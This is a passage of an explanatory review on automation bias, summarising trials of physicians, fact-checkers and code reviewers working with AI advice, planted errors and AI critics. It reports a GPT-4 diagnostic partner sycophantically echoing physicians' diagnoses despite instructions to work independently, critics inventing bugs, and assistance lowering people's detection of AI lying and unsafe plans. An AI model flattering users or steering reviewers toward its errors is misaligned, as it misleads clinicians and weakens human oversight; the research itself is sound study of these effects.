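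*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The 23-point effect is therefore an average that includes physicians who never saw the errors. If the effect was limited to those who consulted ChatGPT, it was about 33 points for them. This figure is rough, since a physician who consulted ChatGPT on one vignette may have ignored it on the next.

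The errors probably affected some physicians more than others. The standard deviation of the reasoning scores was 30.5 points in the group with planted errors and 19.7 in the other group. If every physician had lost the same 23 points on each flawed vignette, the standard deviation would have risen only to about 23. The wider spread suggests that some physicians recognized the error or never saw it and lost few points, while others accepted it and lost many.

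The standard deviations of the top diagnosis scores are close to what all-or-nothing scoring would produce, so the scores approximately equal the share of cases in which the physician was right. Physicians therefore missed the right diagnosis in roughly one case in ten with unmodified advice. If the whole difference in scores came from the three flawed vignettes, they missed it in nearly four in ten of those and got it right in the rest despite the wrong recommendation.

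*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar but smaller gap among radiology residents who read a chatbot's estimates of cancer risk. The residents chose the right management in 84.0% of readings when the estimate was correct and 67.3% when the researchers had made it wrong. The drop was concentrated among residents early in their training.

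### Harm from wrong advice or loss of correct advice

Both groups in the Pakistani trial had a chatbot available, so the difference between their scores combines harm from wrong advice with the loss of correct advice, as in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Even physicians who ignored every error could have scored lower than the other group, which received correct advice on the same vignettes.

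How much each effect contributed depends on how well the physicians would have done alone. Suppose physicians score 85% on the three vignettes with correct advice and 62% on those with wrong advice, a difference of 23 points.

| Score without any advice | Harm from wrong advice | Loss of correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18 points | 5 points |
| 70% | 8 points | 15 points |
| 55% | none (7 points of benefit) | 30 points |

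A flawed recommendation can still contain useful material, which may explain the seemingly implausible result in the last row. The rubric gives credit for plausible alternatives, relevant findings and sensible next steps, and ChatGPT may well have supplied these even where the researchers had changed the main diagnosis.

Other trials give very different estimates of how much physicians gain from correct advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan, 58 physicians trained to use language models diagnosed vignettes with or without one. They scored 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If correct advice helped the physicians in Qazi's trial as much, losing it could explain the entire difference on the flawed vignettes. However, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic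 Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in the United States. If correct advice helped as little in Pakistan, nearly all of the difference was harm caused by the planted errors.

The earlier Pakistani trial resembles Qazi's more closely, since both tested physicians who had taken a course on language models. But its unaided score of 42.6% cannot simply be applied to Qazi's trial. Physicians with a language model scored 13.5 points lower in the earlier trial than the group given unmodified advice did in Qazi's, so the vignettes, the physicians or the model's answers must have differed.

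A third group with no advice would have settled the matter. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* had already reported an experiment with such a group, using an older kind of diagnostic software. Physicians read vignettes with or without an AI's list of possible diagnoses, and those who had the list gave significantly more diagnoses that matched it. Senior physicians and those who said they did not trust AI were more reluctant to adopt the list's diagnoses.

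### Misinformation or automation bias

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who work on diagnostic reasoning, object that Qazi's result shows the ordinary effect of misinformation rather than automation bias. Physicians depend on information they cannot fully check, so false information will make them less accurate whatever its source. A wrong test result in a referral letter, for example, can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Automation bias also requires people to discount contrary information because a machine produced the advice.

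The trial's registry entry defines automation bias by the gap in scores between the groups, so any loss of accuracy from false advice counts as automation bias. The best argument for this definition is that the vignettes contained the evidence needed to detect the errors. The physicians also had conventional reference sources, had taken a course on evaluating chatbot output and could have declined to look at it. Those who accepted an error had therefore discounted contrary information. But the same would be true of a physician who accepted a senior colleague's mistaken note, so this is evidence of insufficient checking but does not establish that the machine caused it.

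An experiment could test whether the stated source matters by giving physicians the same flawed recommendation and telling some that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a colleague. If scores fell by 20 points in both groups, the effect would be ordinary misinformation. If they fell by 20 points in the ChatGPT group and 10 in the colleague group, half of the effect in the ChatGPT group would be due to the belief that a machine had written the advice.

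Such an experiment should also include correct recommendations under both labels. Physicians might accept more of ChatGPT's advice whether it is right or wrong, which would mean that they give the machine more weight in general. That would be sensible if ChatGPT were the more reliable adviser. The case for automation bias would be stronger if the ChatGPT label made physicians accept more errors but not more correct advice.

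The label experiments by Logg and colleagues don't show whether physicians would trust a diagnosis more or less if it were attributed to AI rather than a colleague, because online participants and national security professionals responded differently. A wrong diagnosis harms the patient equally whatever the physician believed about its source. But the choice of remedy depends on whether the source affects physicians' trust, because warning them about AI in particular will help little if they trust a colleague's note just as much.

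### A classifier that patients' outcomes contradicted

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) studied whether physicians stop following a faulty AI once they can see the results. In Qazi's trial, physicians never learned whether their diagnoses were right. The study consisted of two online experiments, with 105 and 118 people who reported working as doctors. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the classification, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

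In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. Physicians nevertheless treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51.0 for the low-sensitivity group. The researchers took 50 as the correct answer for both groups because the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 points.

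In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct answer was zero.

Vinas and colleagues conclude that the AI's labels outweighed the evidence. In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions may have helped hide that evidence. Because they treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, about 65% of that group recovered, compared with about 48% of the other group. Taken alone, these totals seemed to confirm the labels. To find the mistake, a physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients.

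That cannot be the whole explanation, since in the second experiment both groups recovered at the same rate whatever the physicians did, and the ratings still differed by 20 points. Some of the apparent error may come from the question. In both experiments the rating for the highly sensitive group was close to 70, the recovery rate among treated patients. Physicians may have reported how often treated patients got better without subtracting how often untreated patients did. If so, they made a serious mistake about the drug, but one separate from trusting the AI. The labels' influence would then appear in the ratings for the low-sensitivity group, which were about 20 points below the recovery rate the physicians had observed.

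The outcomes were also weaker evidence against the labels than they may seem. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 patients from one group and 17 from the other. With samples that small, the observed recovery rates would often differ by 15 percentage points or more by chance, so a physician could not use them to rule out a modest real difference between the groups. A physician who began with good reason to trust the labels could reasonably have kept giving them some weight.

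Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot completely separate bias from sensible deference. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug and were not told whether anyone had validated the AI. Physicians are also trained to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to. The researchers still argue that the ratings, at least, should have reflected the outcomes.

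These experiments also bear on the objection of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. Vinas's team ran an earlier version of the task with anonymous internet users, who followed the labels in the same way even though the instructions did not emphasize that the labels came from AI. In the first experiment with physicians, how closely they followed the labels was not predicted by whether they viewed AI favourably or believed this AI was reliable. Both findings suggest that people follow an official-looking classification whether or not a machine produced it. But the two versions tested different people, and no experiment gave physicians the same labels from a human source.

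### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

If physicians accept a chatbot's errors because they cannot tell which answers to doubt, telling them may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in using AI. All of them had access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six vignettes, with deliberate errors in the recommendations for three. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

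The light's colour depended on confidence ratings from three language models made by different companies. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registry entry of the same title, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the ratings were averaged. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it was 100%, which required a rating of 100% from all three models. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, for example, ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% would average 80% and produce a red light, while ratings of 95%, 90% and 90% would average about 92% and produce an orange one.

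The researchers call the accuracy figure and the light a nudge, a change in presentation that prompts people to think more carefully. The accuracy figure fits that description, but the light adds new information about the case. If the three models detected a planted error and the light turned red, physicians could improve their scores by distrusting whatever had a red light, without examining the vignette more closely. They would then be relying on a second AI system to decide when to doubt the first. That may be a good way to prevent misdiagnosis, but it is not evidence that physicians' own judgment improved. Since the figure and the light always appeared together, the trial also cannot show whether the figure helped.

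Planted errors probably make the lights look more effective than they would be in a hospital. GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters and also the model whose recommendations the researchers had altered, so it had no particular reason to rate the planted errors highly. When a model makes its own mistake, it may well rate it highly, and models from other companies may make the same mistake if they learned from similar text. The light would then stay orange or even turn green. A fairer test would use the chatbot's own mistakes.

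The average gain of 7.6 points also doesn't show whether physicians rejected more of the wrong recommendations or accepted more of the correct ones once an orange or green light reassured them. The registered objective was to improve performance on vignettes with flawed advice, so only the scores on those three vignettes test it. The other scores matter too, because a red light on a correct recommendation could lead a physician away from the right diagnosis.

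The 7.6 points and the 14 points in the first trial measure different effects, so they don't show that the lights removed half the harm. The 14 points are the difference between receiving correct advice and receiving some flawed advice. The 7.6 points are the difference that the accuracy figure and lights made when both groups received some flawed advice, in a trial with a newer model and different physicians. The interval around the 7.6 points also includes a gain of barely more than one point.

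### Whether the physician or the AI goes first

Another possible remedy is to have physicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared the two orders. They instructed GPT-4 to work as a diagnostic partner and assigned 70 American physicians, almost all in internal medicine, to one of two procedures. In one, the physician answered after reading the AI's analysis of the vignette. In the other, the physician answered first, pasted that answer into the chat with the vignette, and could revise it after seeing the AI's response. The system also compared the two analyses, listing agreements and disagreements and criticizing each diagnosis.

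Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. Physicians who consulted the AI second had scored 75% before they did so. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient's care, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

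The case for letting the AI go first depends on how accurate the AI is. Here the AI alone averaged 87%, compared with 75% for physicians without it, so anything that made physicians defer more would tend to raise their scores. Everett's team planted no errors. If seeing the AI's answer first makes physicians follow it more closely, the order that helped here could do more harm when the AI is wrong.

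Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which physicians deferred to a language model more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, apparently about the same research, reports that the clinicians, who were diagnosing skin diseases, were not misled when the AI was wrong. Greater deference need not increase errors if physicians still reject recommendations that look wrong to them. In the mammogram experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, though, radiologists followed wrong categories almost as often when they had made their own judgment first.

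Physicians who answer before seeing an AI's analysis can still be led to a worse answer. In Everett's trial, the scores of physicians who answered first, which covered the diagnosis and next steps, rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12 (8%). In 11 of those 12, the score fell by only one point out of four. Nobody reconsidered an answer without the AI's help, so some of the changes in both directions may have come from a second look at the case.

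In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed photographs of the ear, saw an image classifier's output and then gave a final answer. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 mistakes and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the correct first diagnosis, so following the AI cannot explain the change. The AI had disagreed in only 13, so counting all 46 as harm from automation bias would overstate that harm more than threefold.

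In the same experiment, clinicians who answered first could tell good advice from bad fairly well. They adopted the AI's diagnosis in at least 84% of cases where it was right and theirs was wrong, but gave up a correct diagnosis in roughly 30% of cases where the AI was wrong. Professors accepted the AI's answer in 66% of disagreements, compared with 80% and 84% for the two groups of residents. But the AI was right in most disagreements, and the clinicians may have known that it was usually reliable. A less accurate system would have given them more opportunities to go wrong.

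Letting the physician go first has another disadvantage, because the chatbot may adjust its answer towards the physician's. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases. In half, the AI went first, and in the other half it received the physician's initial diagnoses with the vignette. The AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it went first and in 48% when it had received them. The AI did this despite instructions to disregard the physician's answers and analyse the case independently. The researchers connect the behaviour to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which earlier research has linked to training on human ratings.

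This kind of agreement may make a physician more confident for no good reason. A second opinion from the AI is useful mainly because it might catch something the physician missed, which is less likely if the AI starts from the physician's list. Hospitals could keep the physician and the AI from influencing each other's first diagnosis by having the AI analyse the case before the physician enters an answer, and by hiding its analysis until the physician has answered. Everett's team did not test this arrangement.

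## Fact-checkers given evidence, reasoning or a verdict

The assistants in the hospital experiments mostly gave people a conclusion. An assistant could instead supply only evidence, such as passages from web pages, and leave the verdict to the person. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches at Google DeepMind. Their raters checked whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were factually accurate.

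The researchers recruited the raters through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, and did not select them for skill at fact-checking. The raters took a short tutorial and could search the web themselves. The 1,918 sentences came from real conversations in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people from a separate pool with fact-checking training rated the accuracy of each sentence, and the majority rating became the gold label.

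The AI was a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on fact-checks by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each one and selected verbatim quotes. It then explained what the quotes implied for each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. These steps produced separate pieces of text, so the researchers could show raters only some of them.

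### Dividing the sentences between people and the AI

The AI's verdict matched the gold label for 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working without it. A majority vote among raters was right 80.6% of the time, although an appendix to the paper gives 84.7%. The AI was not more accurate than people on every kind of sentence.

The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence to find those where people might do better than the AI, and discarded badly formatted runs. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave the majority verdict. For example, if 20 runs gave "accurate" and 13 gave "inaccurate", the confidence was 0.61.

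They then assigned the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or lower to people and kept the AI's verdict for the rest. People were right on 71.3% of those 280 sentences and the AI on 60.5%. The AI's accuracy on the other 1,638 works out at about 92%. This division of labour, which Jain and colleagues call hybridization, raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

The improvement over the AI alone amounts to about 30 sentences. This may be a slight overestimate, because the researchers chose the 0.62 cutoff using the same sentences they measured the improvement on.

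### Nine kinds of help

The 280 sentences are a hard test for an assistant because the people it is supposed to help are already more accurate than it is. In a second round, the researchers divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked alone, and the other nine each saw a different selection of the AI's output. In the instructions, the researchers warned these nine groups several times that the output could be misleading.

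The table shows the main conditions. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the overall scores and regression results in the paper.

| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | about 71% | about 64% | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
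| Verdict and confidence | about 78% | about 53% | about 68% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | about 46% | about 69% |
| Two fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts | about 69% | about 59% | 64.9% |

The paper also gives 69.3% as the unassisted score on all 280 sentences, but only 67.3% fits the breakdown in the first row. The 71.3% in that row matches the first-round score on all 280 sentences by coincidence.

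Reasoning with a verdict helped the most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Every verdict was either "accurate" or "inaccurate", so raters who were marked wrong where the AI was wrong had usually agreed with it; the rest had said they could not judge, which the researchers also counted as wrong. Raters who saw nothing from the AI still agreed with its verdict on about 71% of the sentences it got right and up to 39% of those it got wrong. With the reasoning and verdict shown, these figures rose to 86% and about 55%.

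Agreement with the AI therefore rose by about 15 points when it was right and about 16 points when it was wrong. Almost all of the effect was a shift toward the AI's verdict, regardless of whether it was correct.

When raters saw selected quotes without reasoning or a verdict, their agreement with the AI rose by 8 points where it was right and fell by 2.5 points where it was wrong. The drop could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that the quotes pulled raters toward the AI's mistakes.

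A likely explanation is that the AI's searches were often better than its conclusions. Suppose a sentence says a bridge opened in 1923, and the AI finds a page that gives the year as 1932 but mistakenly treats it as support. A rater who sees only the quote can notice the mismatch, but one who also sees a fluent summary ending in "accurate" has less reason to compare the dates. Selecting quotes also seems to matter, because raters who saw only the raw search results took the longest and gained almost nothing.

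Jain's team sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was right, and they acknowledge that the quotes may have been sound even when the verdict was wrong. The 64% therefore does not show that people can resist misleading evidence. An assistant that selected one-sided quotes could steer raters without stating a verdict. An experimenter would have to plant such quotes to test for this.

It is also unclear which part of the output caused the harm. The harm was statistically significant when raters saw a verdict with either the reasoning or the confidence score, but not when they saw a verdict alone or reasoning without a verdict. Accuracy on the AI's mistakes also fell in those last two groups, by roughly 4 to 8 points. Groups of about 70 people are too small to detect such a drop reliably, so a verdict alone may well be harmful.

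### How secure the two findings are

The evidence that reasoned verdicts do harm is stronger than the evidence that quotes help. Of the nine kinds of help, only showing quotes significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). With nine comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong up to about one time in five. Chance would be much less likely to produce the harm seen with reasoned verdicts (p < 0.001).

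The harm also persisted when raters were offered a bonus for accuracy. Jain's team repeated three of the conditions, this time paying raters who achieved at least 80% accuracy an extra amount equal to their hourly rate. Unassisted raters with this offer were right on 67.1% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% without it, so they probably tried harder.

Even with the bonus, raters who saw the reasoning and verdict were only about 40% accurate on the AI's mistakes, some 27 points below unassisted raters with the same bonus. Every kind of help increased the time spent on each sentence, so these raters were not simply copying the verdict to finish sooner. The bonus reduced the benefit of quotes to 3.5 points, which was no longer significant.

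Errors in the gold labels may exaggerate the harm somewhat. If the trained fact-checkers were wrong about a sentence and the AI was right, a rater whom the AI convinced would appear to have been misled. Such cases are probably more common among difficult sentences. But the researchers reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate, so label errors are unlikely to explain a drop of 16 points.

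Whether an assistant should show a reasoned verdict depends on how often it is right. Showing one led to a gain of about 15 points on the 60% of the 280 sentences that the AI got right and a loss of about 16 points on the other 40%, for a net gain of 2.5 points. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and the shifts had stayed the same, the net gain would have been about 12 points, compared with about 7 for quotes. Reasoned verdicts and quotes would be equally useful if the AI were right about 74% of the time.

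However, an AI that is right 90% of the time would be more accurate than the raters it was helping, who would score about 82%. The reasoned verdict would then be the better kind of help, but accepting the AI's answer without consulting a rater would be more accurate still. Once the AI handles the easy sentences, people are left with those on which its verdicts are least reliable.

### The combined result and the effect of practice

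Jain's team got their best result by combining the division of labour with quotes. They repeated the quotes condition with enough raters for a majority vote, which was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave an accuracy of 91.3% on the whole set, two percentage points higher than with unassisted raters.

Some of that two-point gain probably came from practice. The unassisted votes were from the first round, but the new round was open to everyone who had taken part since. Unassisted raters in a later round had a combined accuracy of 90.3%, even though fewer of them voted on each sentence. Practice could therefore account for about half of the gain attributed to the quotes.

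That later round directly tested whether the assistant still helped people who had become better at the task. Unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 difficult ones, their accuracy had risen from 67.3% in the second round to 74.1%. Showing raters quotes no longer improved their accuracy significantly. Raters who saw the AI's full output, including its confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than those who saw no AI output.

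Practice improved the unassisted raters by 7 points but barely improved the raters with the full output, who had scored about 69% in the second round. People with more skill lose more accuracy each time they replace their own judgment with a less accurate one. A practised rater would score the same 70.0% by adopting the AI's verdict without thought on 30% of the sentences and judging the rest as well as an unassisted rater.

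Other differences between the rounds may have contributed. The people who returned may have been better raters from the start. In the last round they could also join more than one condition, so some "unassisted" raters may have learned from quotes they had seen earlier. Either way, the same assistant had different effects on the same pool of workers at different times.

Results from a single session can be misleading. If Jain's team had stopped after the second round, they would have concluded that quotes raise accuracy by 6 points and that the full output does no harm on average. Neither conclusion held once the raters had improved. A company that chose an assistant after a one-day trial with new workers could end up with one that makes its experienced workers less accurate.

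### When people and AI together beat either alone

In Jain's experiment, people and AI together were more accurate than either alone, which is unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

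Combinations of people and AI usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people, but they outperformed both when people were better. They also tended to lose accuracy on decisions and to gain when the task was to create content. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the average loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022–23.

Comparing the combination of a person and an AI with whichever does better alone is a demanding test, partly because of chance. If the two are equally good, chance will still put one ahead in any particular experiment. The researcher then compares the combination with the luckier score, which makes the combination look worse than it is. The effect is larger in small experiments.

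Jain's results mostly fit this pattern. On the full set of sentences, the AI did better than unassisted raters, and assisted raters fell between the two. On the 280 difficult sentences, unassisted raters did better than the AI, and raters given quotes did better than both. The exception is the practised raters who saw the AI's full output. They were more accurate than the AI to begin with, but seeing its output made them less accurate.

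Better AI models have not removed the loss. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is less certain because it comes from only the 171 of 1,955 comparisons that also measured the AI alone. The agents may also have made mistakes extracting the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

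*AutoAnalysis* also found larger gains over people alone in experiments where the AI explained its answers. This can be consistent with the harm that Jain's team found, because their raters also gained the most from reasoning with a verdict when the AI was right. In an experiment with a mostly reliable AI, that gain would outweigh the harm. *AutoAnalysis* also compared different experiments, so something other than the explanations may have caused the difference.

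Two follow-up projects led by Jain tested a wider range of tasks, again with Prolific workers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) used questions on specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. The language model GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of people. Dividing the questions between the model and people by confidence raised accuracy to only 69.3%, too small a gain to distinguish from chance.

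There was little to gain because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception questions, its confidence predicted whether its answers were correct no better than chance. The method that worked for fact-checking therefore may not work elsewhere.

For the questions on which the AI was least confident, Xu and colleagues also showed people its two most likely answers, each with an explanation. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People did no worse on the AI's mistakes than they had alone, so although Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, it is better described as help that was mostly limited to questions the AI answered correctly.

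The second project, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), did find a loss. The researchers collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including conversations in which an AI might be lying and plans that might be unsafe. Some people saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, another language model, each with a short rationale. The researchers put the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence so that people would not simply defer to its first choice.

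People followed Sonnet's mistakes. On items Sonnet got wrong, the majority vote of three people was right 36.7% of the time without its help and 20.6% with it. On items Sonnet got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%.

A second method was meant to keep people more involved. Gemini divided each task into smaller questions, suggested answers where it was confident and left the rest to the person. In at least one dataset, it suggested answers to nearly all the questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers. With this method, people were correct on 21.8% of the items that Gemini got wrong, compared with 36.2% without help. On items that Gemini got right, their accuracy was 11.5 points higher than without help.

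Some of these losses were on safety judgments. People recognized 89.7% of the unsafe detailed plans without help, 81.2% when they saw Sonnet's three answers, and 84.9% when they worked through Gemini's smaller questions.

Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons between assisted and unassisted people are observational, so differences between the groups may have contributed to the results. They also classified items by whether the model was right when answering alone, but the answers people saw may sometimes have differed. On one set of factual questions, the model could search the web when working alone but not when helping people. Accuracy on that set fell by 26.3 points among people who saw Sonnet's three answers, and part of that loss may have occurred because the assistant was weaker without search.

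Neither follow-up tested quotes without an answer. Shi's team call this approach a promising starting point for future work, but the only direct evidence for it in these experiments comes from Jain's raters, who stopped benefiting from it as they improved.

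## Reviewers of summaries and code given AI-written critiques

An AI critic reads an answer and writes a critique, a list of alleged flaws, for the person grading that answer. Its job is narrower than that of the fact-checkers' assistant, which could judge a sentence accurate or inaccurate. OpenAI developed critics to improve RLHF, the training on human ratings described earlier, because raters overlook mistakes in long or technical answers.

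### Summaries with suggested flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested AI-written critiques with reviewers of summaries. The reviewers, called labellers, were fluent English speakers whom OpenAI hired as hourly contractors. Each received a passage of up to about 3,000 words, a question such as what the setting of the story was, and a short answer. They listed as many flaws in the answer as they could and rated it from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect.

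For each question, half of the labellers worked without AI critiques. The other half saw up to eight critiques from a language model, with duplicates removed and the ones the model rated most helpful listed first. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it.

With the critiques, labellers reported about 50% more flaws than unassisted labellers did, in roughly the same time. They took about two-thirds of these flaws from the model, editing only 15.3% of the ones they took, and wrote about half as many of their own as unassisted labellers did. They would have noticed some of the flaws the model listed anyway, and clicking was easier than typing, but they may also have searched less.

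Labellers were selective, using roughly one critique per summary from a list of up to eight. In an earlier trial, though, labellers reported more flaws when they saw more critiques, with an average of 0.74 flaws per answer without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight. Longer lists probably contained more real flaws, but a long list could also make a good summary look bad.

To test whether the reported flaws were real, Saunders and colleagues asked some labellers to write misleading summaries, each with a serious, hard-to-spot flaw. The writers later checked which flaws other people had reported. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it.

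| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Reported flaws that the writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid flaws reported per summary | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

Labellers found 27% of planted flaws without critiques and 45% with them. That is an increase of two-thirds, though it is given as 50% in the paper's introduction. This result is the experiment's best evidence that critiques help, because the writers knew what was wrong with their summaries. Even so, labellers with critiques missed more than half of the planted flaws.

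The critiques also led labellers to report more invalid flaws. About a third of the additional flaws they reported were invalid. The valid share of all reported flaws barely changed, so the critiques did not make labellers noticeably less careful about each flaw.

### Lower ratings for the same answers

The critiques also lowered the overall ratings of model-written answers, from an average of 5.6 among unassisted labellers to 4.9 among assisted labellers. Assisted labellers criticized 78% of the answers, compared with 54% for unassisted labellers.

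When Saunders's team collected their training data, they required at least one criticism for any rating below 7, so any answer without criticism got a perfect 7. If the same rule applied here, the answers that labellers criticized averaged about 4.4 without assistance and 4.3 with it. Almost all of the 0.7-point drop would then come from the additional 24% of answers that labellers criticized with assistance. If the other ratings stayed the same, those answers fell from 7 to about 4, a steep penalty given that most of the additional flaws were minor.

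It is unclear whether the lower ratings were more accurate. The writers judged validity only for the misleading summaries, all of which deserved low ratings, so a labeller who marked down everything would have looked more accurate on them. The model also had to produce critiques even when an answer was perfect, so labellers saw alleged flaws in good summaries too. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a sound critique of a poor one. Including summaries that experts had checked and found faultless would have shown how often critiques lowered the ratings of good answers.

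### Code reviewers who start from the critic's comments

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied the method to computer code and trained the critic itself with RLHF. To get code with known bugs, they had contractors insert bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. In one example, a function created several separate empty lists, and the contractor changed it to create several references to a single list, so that editing one would change them all. The contractor then described the bug as they would in a code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.

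The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description. The contractor rated whether each critique mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it contained trivial complaints or invented bugs. The researchers used the overall rankings to train the reward model for CriticGPT, their GPT-4 critic.

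The researchers then studied how people review code with a critic's help. Contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT wrote their own critiques of programs. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a program. They could run the code and consult manuals. On some tasks, the answer box already contained the critic's comments.

Contractors often deleted the AI critic's comments or kept them unchanged. They less often reworded a comment or added one of their own. Other contractors, who did not know who had written each critique, compared the resulting critiques.

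People wrote much more comprehensive critiques with CriticGPT than without it, but these were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. This fits the way they worked, since they deleted its comments and rarely added any. Critiques by people alone had the fewest invented bugs and trivial complaints, CriticGPT's had many more, and those by teams of a person and CriticGPT fell in between. On naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons and the teams' critiques to human ones in 60%. The difference between the two rates could easily be chance.

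The contractors therefore removed some of the critic's invented bugs but let others through, and their critiques contained false claims more often than those contractors wrote alone. Both steering by the critic and the greater length of the assisted critiques may have contributed to this difference. The reviewers recorded whether a critique contained at least one invented bug, and contractors wrote more comments when they had help. If one comment in 20 is false, whoever writes it, a critique with two comments has about a 10% chance of containing a false one, and a critique with four has about a 19% chance. Separating steering from length would require data on the share of individual comments that were false.

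The counts of invented bugs also depend on reviewers noticing them. Reviewers agreed much more often on whether a critique included a known bug than on whether it contained trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues note that contractors may struggle to check obscure claims, and if one contractor missed a false claim, others may well have missed it too.

Critics that caught more real bugs also invented more, largely because they made more claims. The researchers could adjust how many problems CriticGPT listed but did not know which setting would produce the best ratings for training.

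### Answers first marked "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also used CriticGPT to re-examine answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had marked "flawless". CriticGPT had been trained to review code, but most of these answers were not code. Whenever its critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor indicated that the critic had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of answers that a first rater had called flawless.

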